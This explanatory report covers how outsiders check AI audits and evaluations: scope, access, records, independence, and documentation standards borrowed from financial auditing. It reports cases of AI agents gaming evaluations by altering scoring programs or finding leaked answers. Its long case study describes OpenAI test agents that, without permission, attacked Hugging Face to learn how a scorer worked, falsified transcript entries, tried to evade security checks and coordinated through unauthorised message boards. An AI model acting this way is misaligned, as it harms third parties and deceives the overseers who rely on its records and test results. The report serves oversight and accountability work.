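# Independent checking of AI audits and evaluations: scope, access, documentation and accountability

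## What does it mean to check an AI audit?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated claims or criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Employers commission audits of hiring software to find out whether it treats some groups of applicants worse than others. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, invite outside groups to test for dangerous abilities before release. Most people who rely on the results, such as customers, regulators, insurers and journalists, took no part in the work and see only a report. Checking an audit means finding out whether its conclusion is justified, rather than taking the auditor's word for it.

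The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations and about the controls around it. The agency wanted broader claims of trustworthiness to rest on methods that others can replicate. It also relayed a worry about "audit-washing", in which a company uses weak audit criteria to make its system look better than it is.

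### Evaluations, audits and the people who do them

An evaluation tests or measures what an AI system does, for example by recording its success rate on a set of tasks. An audit may include evaluations, but the auditor must also compare the evidence with a claim or a standard and reach a conclusion. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Under these guidelines, the evidence must be verifiable, and auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

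Writers on AI define these terms a little differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an audit to have an identified target and the aim of holding someone to account, which excludes studies of fairness in the abstract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends "evaluation" to the study of organisations as well as models, and uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true.

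The older vocabulary of product testing sorts reviews by who does them. Under *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vendor that tests its own hiring tool does first-party work, even if it brings in a consultant and directs the consultant's work. An employer that tests the tool before buying it does second-party work, because it has a user's interest in the product. People who are independent of the provider and have no such interest do third-party work.

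AI researchers have not kept to this scheme, and they disagree most about how to classify an auditor the developer pays. If a developer hires a consultancy to audit its model, *Conformity assessment* would allow the label "third-party" as long as the developer does not control the consultancy. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the same firm second-party and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor, which it also distinguishes from a third-party one. Birhane and colleagues would call it "internal", as they do any auditor with a contract with the audited company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is closer to the product-testing usage, in which ostensibly independent parties are engaged to carry out third-party audits. The classification of regulators also varies, with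 ISO/IEC listing some of them under second-party work and ISO under third-party.

From here on, third-party review means an audit, evaluation or investigation by people outside the organisation under review, its customers and its suppliers. An outside laboratory that charges the developer for the review still counts, so readers have to find out separately who paid and on what terms.

### Four kinds of check

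A second person can test a finding in four ways. Each reuses less of the original work than the one before, so the finding can fail in more ways.

| Check | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Follows the finding back to the records behind it | The report and the retained records |
| Reproduction | Calculates the result again from the original records and analysis code | The records, the code and the counting rules |
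| Rerun | Runs the same tests again on the same system | The tests, the original set-up and the system itself |
| Replication | Tests the same claim with newly built tests or newly gathered data | A clear statement of the claim, and the system or new data about it |

The terms "reproduce" and "replicate" need defining because scientists use them in contradictory ways. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed publications across many fields. Some used the two words interchangeably, and those that distinguished them mostly followed one of two opposing conventions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its two definitions in 2020 to match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, ACM, 2020). A "Results Replicated" badge awarded in April 2020 therefore means the same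 as a "Results Reproduced" badge awarded in June 2020.

This report follows the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) in using "reproduction" for work from the original data and code, and "replication" for work that collects new data on the same question. A rerun falls between the two, since it keeps the old tests but collects new outputs. Reruns matter a great deal in AI, but neither the National Academies nor ACM has a separate word for them. A rerun looks like a replication under the National Academies' wording, because the data are new, but like a reproduction under ACM's current wording, because the set-up is the same. Readers told only that someone "reproduced" an AI evaluation should find out whether anyone ran the model again.

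### One finding, checked four ways

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks. The evaluator lists the tasks and the model version in the report and has kept a step-by-step log of each attempt.

With these, a second reviewer can trace the figure to a particular system and particular attempts. Tracing can expose a number with no evidence to support it, a score that belongs to an older version of the model, or a set of tasks other than the one described. Reading the logs closely can also reveal passes that a model got without doing the work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gathers such cases from several testing groups, all involving agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Some agents found the answers to security puzzles in online blogs. Others looked up later versions of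 the code they were supposed to repair, or altered the scoring program so that it reported success. If six of the 60 passes happened in these ways, the total would still be 60, and a reviewer would have to read the logs to find out.

Next the reviewer recounts the results in the logs and gets 60 again. This recount, called a reproduction, catches arithmetic mistakes, a faulty analysis script, and failed attempts that the evaluator logged but left out of the total. It shows that the reported number follows from the records, but not that the records are right. If the grading program marked ten wrong answers as correct and the reviewer simply adds up its marks, the new total will contain the same error.

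Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer runs the same tasks on the same model and gets 55. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so scores normally vary between runs, and chance could easily explain a gap of five tasks. The rerun supports the claim that the model solves somewhat more than half the tasks, but it is also a reason not to treat 60 as a precise figure. A score of 30 would suggest that the evaluator had reported a lucky run or picked the best of several, that the report had left out some setting of the harness (the software around the model during the test), or that the developer had changed the model without changing its name. A rerun cannot show that the tasks themselves are bad, because it uses the same ones.

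Finally, the reviewer writes 100 new tasks of the same kind, and the model solves 40. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop of 20. The original tasks may have been in the model's training data, so that it had memorized the solutions, or they may have allowed a shortcut that the new ones do not. In either case, the original score of 60 overstated the model's ability. The new tasks may instead be harder, in which case neither evaluator made a mistake. The National Academies likewise say of science in general that a failure to replicate calls for investigation but does not by itself establish that anyone was wrong. Here the reviewer could give both sets to skilled people who have seen neither. If they also do worse on the new set, difficulty is the likely cause. Until someone has done this, a reader can say that the model solved 60 of the original tasks, but not that it solves about 60%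 of tasks like them.

Replication is the strongest of the four checks and requires the fewest of the first evaluator's records, but it does not replace the other three. When the numbers disagree, as they do here, a reviewer without the old logs has little to go on in explaining why. New outputs cannot replace lost ones either. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to recompute past claims for 124 units of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI tests, from the evidence attached to them. They succeeded for 14. The other 110 lacked necessary evidence, such as the results for the systems under comparison or the record of how a judge had graded the answers. Most of the tests could still be run, but Qin and Tong chose not to fill the gaps with fresh runs, reasoning that a fresh run answers a new question and cannot show what happened the first time. They examined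 only one collection on one date, so their figures do not measure how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Independent, reproducible, correct

A review can be independent without having been checked, though people often treat the two as the same. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. That gives readers some reason to think that nobody else influenced the result, but it doesn't give them the evidence behind it. If an independent laboratory publishes only one sentence, that a model "showed no dangerous capability", outsiders can decide whether to trust the laboratory but can't check the finding. A developer's own staff have an obvious interest in the outcome, but if they publish their tasks, logs and code, outsiders can recount every score.

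An auditor's independence can conflict with access. Birhane and colleagues observe that auditors with no formal tie to a company typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. An auditor under contract may see far more but may have to keep much of it confidential.

A finding can also be wrong even if every recount gives the same result. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent and talks to a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which better models did worse than weaker ones, then read the logs. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty: nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy the model had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers used AI judges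 to find candidates and then checked each task by hand.

The usual score on this test is the share of tasks that a model completes on all five attempts. Across 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% after the researchers removed the faulty tasks. Both percentages come to about ten tasks, so nearly all the successes came from the sound half of the test. Recounting the original results would have given 20.8% again, and a careful rerun would have come close, because the faults were in the tasks.

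Sometimes the records are sound, but the result depends on a choice that the report never mentions. Qin and Tong give an example from AgentDojo, a test of how often an attacker can hijack a model. Under the published way of counting, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 about 21% of the time and against GPT-4o-mini about 27%, which makes Gemini the safer of the two. Under another documented rule for which cases to count, which Qin and Tong class as disputed, the figures are 32% and 20%, which makes GPT-4o-mini safer. Claude 3.5 is the safest under both rules. Both calculations use the same attack outcomes, and a second person could reproduce either ranking exactly, so a reader who wants to know whether Gemini or GPT-4o-mini is safer has to decide which rule fits the purpose.

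A correct measurement may not be relevant to the reader's question. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish *internal validity*, whether a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure, from *external validity*, whether that ability carries over to real use. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the sound airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbade. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two, and recalculating the headline score would not reveal it.

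### What decides whether anyone can check

Whether an outsider can carry out any of the four checks depends on arrangements the parties usually make before the work begins. One of these is the scope, which defines the system, version, period, questions and criteria a review covers, and what it leaves out. Someone who wants to replicate a finding needs the scope to know which claim to test. "Solved 60 of these 100 tasks" and "can do this kind of work" need different evidence, and a reader can confuse the two if the scope is vague.

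Records make it possible to trace and reproduce findings. A finding's evidence trail consists of the logs, transcripts, code and notes of judgements that connect it to what the reviewer observed. If nobody keeps these records, they cannot be recovered later.

Reruns and most replications usually require access to the system itself. This ranges from black-box access, which lets a checker send inputs and see outputs, to white-box access, which lets a checker inspect the model's internals. The developer of a closed model normally decides who gets which kind of access, and may promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations. The framework provided for outside evaluation only where OpenAI judged that a release warranted it. It contained no explicit commitment to replication except in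 the deeper assessments that OpenAI's safety advisers can request.

Publication rights determine what a reviewer may publish and when, and whether the developer may remove material first. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access to non-public information mostly through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these reviews. If the contract allows only a summary that the developer has edited, readers can't check any of the reviewer's work, even if the reviewer traced, recounted and reran everything.

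## How does the scope of a review decide what its findings mean?

Reviewers use the scope to decide what to examine, and readers need it to know what the findings cover. If an auditor finds no bias in one version of a hiring tool, as one employer used it last spring, the finding applies only to that version, as used by that employer during that period. Press releases tend to omit these limits, and a company that paid for a favorable audit has little reason to restore them.

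### The parts of a scope

A complete scope has nine parts, and leaving one out invites a particular misreading.

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement under test | The company decides what the audit proved after seeing the result |
| System and version | The product, model and settings under review | Buyers credit last year's result to this year's version |
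| Period | The dates of the events or records | Readers assume the reviewer cleared events outside those dates |
| Questions | What the reviewer agreed to answer | Readers take silence on a subject as good news |
| Criteria | The standard for passing | Nobody can tell whether passing was hard |
| Procedures | What the reviewer did, and on how much material | A morning of interviews passes for a test of the system |
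| Exclusions | What the reviewer deliberately left out | Nobody can tell "found nothing" from "did not look" |
| Who set the scope | Which side chose each part | Readers cannot see whether the company steered the reviewer away from a problem |
| Changes | What the parties altered along the way, when and why | A question with an awkward answer can vanish from the final report |

People often confuse the claim an audit tests with the criteria used to judge it. Suppose the claim is that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and the data show that it passes 50% of 5,000 men and 42% of 5,000 women. US employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb under which the lower pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher one. Here it is 84%, so the tool meets that standard. An auditor who instead tests whether chance could explain the gap will conclude that it can't, because eight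 points is far too large a difference for groups of that size. If each auditor reports only "bias found" or "no bias found", a reader can't tell that they agree on the data and disagree only about the standard.

The company under review usually proposes the scope, because it knows its own systems and has to find the staff and the data. It also knows better than anyone where the problems are, so it could propose a scope that leaves them out. Readers don't have to assume bad faith, but they do need to know who set the scope and whether a gap is there because the reviewer ran out of time or because the company wanted it.

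### A hiring tool and a safety policy

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants, including from recorded video interviews. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, to audit only one use of its products, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and argued in Fast Company that month that it could not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had not examined facial analysis or predictions of employee performance, which had drawn much of the criticism of HireVue.

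ORCAA's finding may have been entirely right about the assessments ORCAA reviewed. But HireVue's announcement repeated the conclusion without saying which assessments those were, a problem that a few more words would have fixed.

A review can also cover a whole company without assessing whether its models are safe, which is the question most readers care about. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, Anthropic committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year. The reviewer was to assess whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, and the policy expressly excluded substantive outcomes from the review. Under such a scope, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested a model on schedule, written up the results and sent them to the people who had to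 approve them, but would not assess whether the tests were any good or the model was safe.

A finding of compliance is still useful. Two reviewers are likely to agree on whether a dated document exists, and a company that skips its own steps gives outsiders a reason to doubt the rest. But a headline saying that Anthropic "passed an independent safety review" would be wrong. Anthropic has also revised the policy several times since, so a finding of compliance means little unless the reviewer names the version they checked against.

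### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began to work together without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the work in enough detail to examine the scope part by part.

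On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only for testing, or intend them for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
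7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely follow ones from a proposal that METR had published the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes that proposal, under which companies would log such incidents systematically and outsiders would ideally investigate the most serious ones. OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It had an interest in the answer, because a "yes" places part of the cause in a benchmark that other people wrote. The question was still sensible, and the answer was "yes".

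METR also proposed questions that the agreement left out. Wijk and colleagues list three: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and what might correct it. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did, but not how OpenAI had come to train agents that would do it.

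OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. The outside researchers had not seen it beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their review, so they did not vouch for anything in it. Readers could easily have missed this, since most would have encountered the two documents together, as in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

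#### The period

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It told Wijk and colleagues that the period began on the day a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems and ended on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The researchers' own data and Hugging Face's published account both supported the end date. Checking whether the start date marked the first such access was out of scope, so the researchers had only OpenAI's statement for it.

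The evidence covers much less than the full eighteen-day window. A system reset on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before it. Almost everything else they read dates from 7 July or later. For the first eleven days, the review therefore relies on that transcript and on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

Accounts of the window therefore differ. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and Forlini both say that OpenAI put 7 to 13 July in scope, while the full report gives the longer window. The shorter window misstates the formal scope but better describes what the researchers examined.

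Relevant events before and after each window were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

#### The system, the access and the money

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The researchers could not query the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could change an instruction and rerun the model to see whether it behaved differently. The researchers had to work from what the agents had already written.

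The reviewers also had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI supplied them several times, in growing amounts. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis because three people could not read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers checked what they could by hand, and they list their reliance on AI among the main limitations of their work. The AI analysts missed a large amount of data in one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which led them to describe bad behaviour too favourably. The researchers could not rule out that the AI analysts had deliberately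 deceived them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the researchers estimate that they spent about $400,000 of this credit. The credit was useful only for the investigation, so it differs from income, but it made the researchers depend on OpenAI for the means of doing the work as well as for the evidence. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could use the models, and raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

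OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, it also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, and in the public version they paraphrased some of the others, marking these with special brackets. The first page carries a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the conclusions the researchers were allowed to reach, not material that might have mattered to an excluded question.

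### How the findings changed as the data grew

OpenAI and the researchers first planned two days on site but ended up with six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. In an appendix, Wijk and colleagues record what they received, when they received it, and how it changed their understanding. Few reviews publish such a record, and it is the report's best evidence of how far its findings can be trusted.

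On the first visit, the researchers started with a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full message board late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or what was missing.

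After that visit, they proposed a broader set of data but offered to proceed with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. It invited them back to spend more time with the roughly 285 transcripts already available.

The second visit showed that those transcripts left out much of the relevant activity. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of them. OpenAI searched further and traced six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The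 rest was probably missing because OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion that it already knew about.

The revised draft listed the missing activity as a limitation. OpenAI then gathered a larger set of transcripts after all, using a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board in the relevant week. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, bringing their total to about 1,300.

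With the new transcripts, the researchers could see who had written and who had read many of the messages. They could also follow large joint projects over several days, whereas after the second visit they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They learned that a term they had taken for a stage in one of these projects was an agent's name. They also discovered that agents had altered some of the records. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries that an earlier search for deception had missed.

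This last discovery affects every finding that rests on the transcripts. All the alterations the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed anything much larger, but say they cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had stopped at the planned two days, the public report would have relied on the altered records without mentioning the alterations.

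#### The coverage test

On the last visit, the researchers repeated their sampling test on the full set. They again took 100 random messages and had AI analysts look for the origin of each. The analysts found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases. Wijk and colleagues believe that six more messages came from agents in the set, though the action was missing, for example because the transcript broke off too early. They could not place the remaining message. They conclude that agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

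The report includes the counts, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The results table has a small error. It lists seven messages with a known agent and no known action, while the text has six, so the table's rows add up to 101. The estimate still holds, but a sample of 100 is fairly small. With one failure in 100, the true share could by chance be as low as about 95%, so "well over 95%" also depends on other evidence, such as the simple rule OpenAI had used to select the transcripts.

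The test also can't measure what agents did outside the main board, because every message in it came from there. A larger sample from the board would not fix this. The researchers knew that agents had communicated through other channels but judged these to be minor, partly based on an OpenAI estimate that they did not examine carefully.

The researchers also acknowledge that some passages in the report describe experiments from the earlier visits that they did not manage to repeat on the full data, so these passages may leave out relevant events. For instance, the examples of agents trying to avoid automated security checks come from the set of about 285. Wijk and colleagues tried to mark such passages in footnotes so that readers can give them less weight, but newspaper summaries leave the footnotes out.

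### What an outsider could check

The report describes in detail how the researchers worked, but it does not include the transcripts or the messages. Outsiders can verify some findings more fully than others.

The most widely repeated number is that about 700 agents joined the attack. An outsider can trace it only to a description of the method. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript and flag agents that were attacking Hugging Face or clearly supporting the attack. The count therefore includes agents doing preparatory work, which a reader of the headline would not guess. Reproducing it would require the transcripts, which OpenAI has. A rerun is impossible because the main model is locked away. Partial replication might be possible using Hugging Face's own records of the intrusion. Those records could confirm the timing and general scale, but they may not separate one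 agent's activity from another's.

The review also substantially corrected the public account of why the agents broke in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal solutions to the test. The outside researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Most often they joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

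An outsider can trace the finding to the published excerpts, which show agents reasoning in this way. The excerpts cannot show that the motive was the most common one, because the researchers chose at most thirty, for their importance, from material that AI analysts had mostly selected. Reproducing the finding would again require the full transcripts. A second reviewer who had them might do well to use another company's model to read them, given what the researchers say about GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy for the agents.

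The answer to OpenAI's own question, whether the test contributed, is the easiest to check from outside. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break in the permitted way, a figure anyone can look up in their public paper. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents stuck on such tasks went looking for ways to cheat. A laboratory could test the general claim by giving available models a mixture of possible and impossible tasks, in a properly sealed environment, and comparing how often they cheat on each kind. Clearly more cheating on the impossible tasks would support the explanation. It would not settle what happened in July, because the main model has never been available to the public and OpenAI had turned off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test.

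OpenAI's report supports the same conclusion. Forlini writes that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board related to the hardest 22%. This is a weaker check than it seems, because OpenAI was describing the same incident from its own records and had wanted the question asked.

### Was it independent?

Critics objected more to the review's terms than to its findings. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's conditions had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he compared the review to an air crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) noted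 that the researchers focused on one week in July, while OpenAI itself said its teams had seen warning signs as early as May.

Wildeford's comparison is partly fair. The researchers could not access the main model or the messages from before 6 July, though OpenAI had deleted those messages while dealing with an earlier security problem, before the attack on Hugging Face began. The researchers eventually got nearly all the transcripts relevant to the main board. But they had too little time, and the report mentions several analyses that nobody managed to read properly.

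David Krueger, who works on responsible AI at the University of Montreal, objected more generally that METR and groups like it can do this work only if companies keep letting them in, so they have to consider how much scrutiny a company will put up with. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion," he told Nolan. He wanted dozens of investigators who didn't have to stay on good terms with the company and had all the time and access they needed.

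Commenters on an online forum went further. One argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it, supply the tools and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Another complained that the researchers had relied on a model that had itself taken part in the attack. Several critics praised the researchers and blamed OpenAI. Others were glad to have the report, because otherwise they would have had only OpenAI's account.

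The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's report disappointing, with most of his open questions unanswered, and thought the outside report far more revealing. A company with complete control over the outside report would hardly have let it describe the company's agents organising in the hundreds and tampering with records.

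The researchers had foreseen much of the criticism. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from sharing information about such incidents. No US law obliged OpenAI to give them access. If a company invites investigators and suffers for it, the next company may not invite them. The researchers acknowledge that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, praise OpenAI for being forthcoming, and call the exercise a strong precedent.

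Reviewers rarely admit to such pressure. The admission makes the report more credible because it tells readers that the pressure existed, but also less credible because they don't know which sentences it changed. OpenAI also sent comments that went beyond redactions, and the researchers altered structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI's influence probably had little effect on numbers such as the coverage estimate. It is more likely to have affected the report's overall judgements of OpenAI's conduct, including the praise.

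The ISO/IEC definition of independence is about control, which OpenAI and the researchers divided between them. OpenAI controlled the dates, the supply of data and the removal of non-public material, and it had to agree to the final list of questions. The researchers controlled their analysis and could make the terms public. "Outside review on terms set largely by the company" would describe the arrangement better than "independent investigation".

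The value of the "precedent" depends on which parts of the arrangement later companies copy. Returning twice with more data and publishing the coverage test would be good habits to establish, but letting the company choose the window and excluding any wider pattern would not. The exclusion turned out to matter within two weeks of publication, when OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that its agents had also taken over a German wiki. Nolan relates that outside researchers who studied the site found the agents had used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating.

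Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues could only mention this hint of a pattern in a footnote because the question was out of scope. A broader review might not have uncovered the wiki, but it would have allowed them to ask OpenAI directly about other incidents and to report what the company answered or declined to answer.

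Axios quotes Cotra, one of the three researchers, as arguing for common rules enforced "uniformly and fairly". She was discussing how companies train and test their models, but such rules would also help with reviews. If every developer had to admit investigators after a serious incident, on terms it did not write, no company would be at a disadvantage for letting them in, and investigators would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

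## What must be written down so that a second reviewer can follow the first?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the financial auditors of companies listed in the United States, already has a rule on what auditors must write down. Its standard *AS 1215* requires them to keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the work understand what they did, when, on how much material, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and the dates of both. In drafting the standard, the PCAOB drew on a similar rule for US government audits.

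The international standard ISA 230 contains nearly the same test. In the British edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), the stranger must also be able to follow the significant judgements behind the conclusions. (The FRC, or Financial Reporting Council, is the UK's audit regulator.)

### What the test demands

The imagined reader knows how audits work and has studied the company's industry, so the auditor doesn't have to explain the basics. But this reader has only the file. Under both standards, an auditor may clarify the records in conversation but can't use conversation as a substitute for them.

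An auditor who checks a sample of invoices must record enough for someone else to find the same ones. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor records that the sample started at invoice 452 and included every 40th invoice after it. An AI evaluator who ran 100 tasks out of 1,000 could similarly list the task numbers, or keep the code and random seed that picked them.

Auditors must also keep on file any evidence that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, any disagreements within the team, and a record of what they did about each. By the same rule, an evaluator who concludes that a model can't carry out a cyberattack would keep the transcript of the one attempt that nearly worked.

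US auditors have 14 days after releasing a report to assemble the final file, and British auditors have 60. After that, they may not delete anything during the retention period, which is at least seven years in the US. They may add material, but each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. These rules make it harder to build a justification after someone has questioned the result. The FRC also says that notes written after the work tend to be less accurate than notes written during it.

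The first reviewer doesn't have to keep everything. British auditors, for example, don't have to document every matter they considered, and they may throw away superseded drafts and notes of half-formed thoughts.

An audit file can serve a second reviewer without being published. In financial auditing, supervisors, successor auditors and official inspectors may read the file, while shareholders normally see only the auditor's report. The public therefore benefits from the file only if someone entitled to read it does so. Most AI evaluators are not subject to official inspection, which may be why designers of AI reporting schemes have concentrated on the published report.

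AI evaluators can still decide what to record separately from what to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. An evaluator could withhold dangerous biology questions from the public and still pass the experienced-auditor test, as long as a qualified second reviewer could see them.

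### What the AI reporting schemes add

#### The people and the terms

A reader needs to know something about the reviewers before relying on their judgement. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard summary in which evaluators would provide six kinds of context, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations. They graded 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published from 2023 to 2025. For each kind of context, a report scored 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

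| Context | What the card should contain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The system, the purpose and the type of test | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
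| Integrity | How someone selected them, and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and where to send corrections | 1.10 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or pay. The three that covered selection or pay were developers' own papers, two from Google and one from Cohere. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes covered either, although who paid matters most when outsiders do the work. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, disclosed both their access and their funding.

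The scores measure disclosure only. A team that wrote "nobody reviewed this, for the following reasons" would get full marks for review.

#### The test and what its result would mean

Developers usually publish a model report, also called a system card, alongside a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. Many cover basics, such as the number of questions, the scoring method and the exact model version. Others cover the reasoning from a score to a decision. Developers should state which results would indicate a dangerous capability or rule one out, and what evidence would overturn their conclusion. They should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer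 should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. At least one developer met 16 of the 23 criteria (counting alternatives together) in full or in part, and none met the other seven. No report contained a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the conclusion would be wrong.

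Some omissions changed what readers would conclude from the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Under the criteria, developers should report differences of this kind.

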